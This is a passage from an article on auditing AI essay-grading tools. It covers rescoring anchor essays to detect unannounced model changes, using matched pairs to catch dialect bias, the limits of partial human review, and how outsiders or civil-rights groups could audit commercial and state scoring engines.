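Rescoring 20 anchor essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time. The 19-point shift required about 100 essays. This check is small enough to run every month, and a school should do so even without an announced update, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Sunkavalli also had the same 12 essays scored at intervals during the study to catch unannounced changes. This caught the provider's withdrawal of access to Sonnet 4 partway through.

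Twenty ordinary anchor essays will reveal a change in severity but not a new dialect penalty. The monitoring set should therefore include some matched pairs, and the school should repeat the full audit after a major update. Anthropic says in an update on its election safeguards that it tests each new model's political even-handedness before launch, but that test doesn't cover grading, so a school still has to run its own. Meng and colleagues expect audit results to go out of date quickly and advise testing as close as possible to the time of use.

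Some companies keep people involved instead. At Christodoulou and Wheadon's company, AI makes 90 percent of the comparisons and people make 10 percent, so that a person sees every piece of writing twice. They say this would alert them immediately to any problem with the AI. The AI agrees with human judges 82 to 83 percent of the time, and a general failure would probably be caught. But if agreement fell by 10 percentage points only for essays in a dialect that 3 percent of students use, overall agreement would fall by 0.3 points, and nobody would notice without looking at those essays separately.

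### Testing from outside

Outsiders can do most of this with any tool that accepts essays from the public. They don't need to see inside the model, because every test compares inputs with outputs. The tests also cover the whole product students use, including any hidden instructions the company has added. Sunkavalli, working independently, spent about $460 on more than 110,000 requests. At that price, scoring 138 pairs for each of ten features, three times each, would cost about $35, although newer models may cost more. Most of the expense is in writing and checking the pairs.

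Outsiders can also use public collections such as PERSUADE, but a model may have been trained on these essays. Newly written pairs avoid this problem. Sunkavalli looked for memorised passages and found none, but described the check as weak.

An outside auditor can't keep the product on one version, so the test should be short and should score the same essays at the start and end. If those scores differ, the product may have changed during the test. The auditor also can't tell whether a bias comes from the model, the hidden instructions or a later adjustment to the scores, so the audit can show that a product has a problem but not how to fix it.

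State tests are harder to audit because outsiders can't submit essays to the engine. A university or civil-rights group could write a set of matched and opposed pairs, keep it secret, and ask the agency to run it under observation. It could also ask the agency to publish figures it may already have. Texas, for example, could publish the results of its random human checks for more groups, including Asian students. The secret pairs would be more informative because they could also reveal biases that the engine shares with its human raters.
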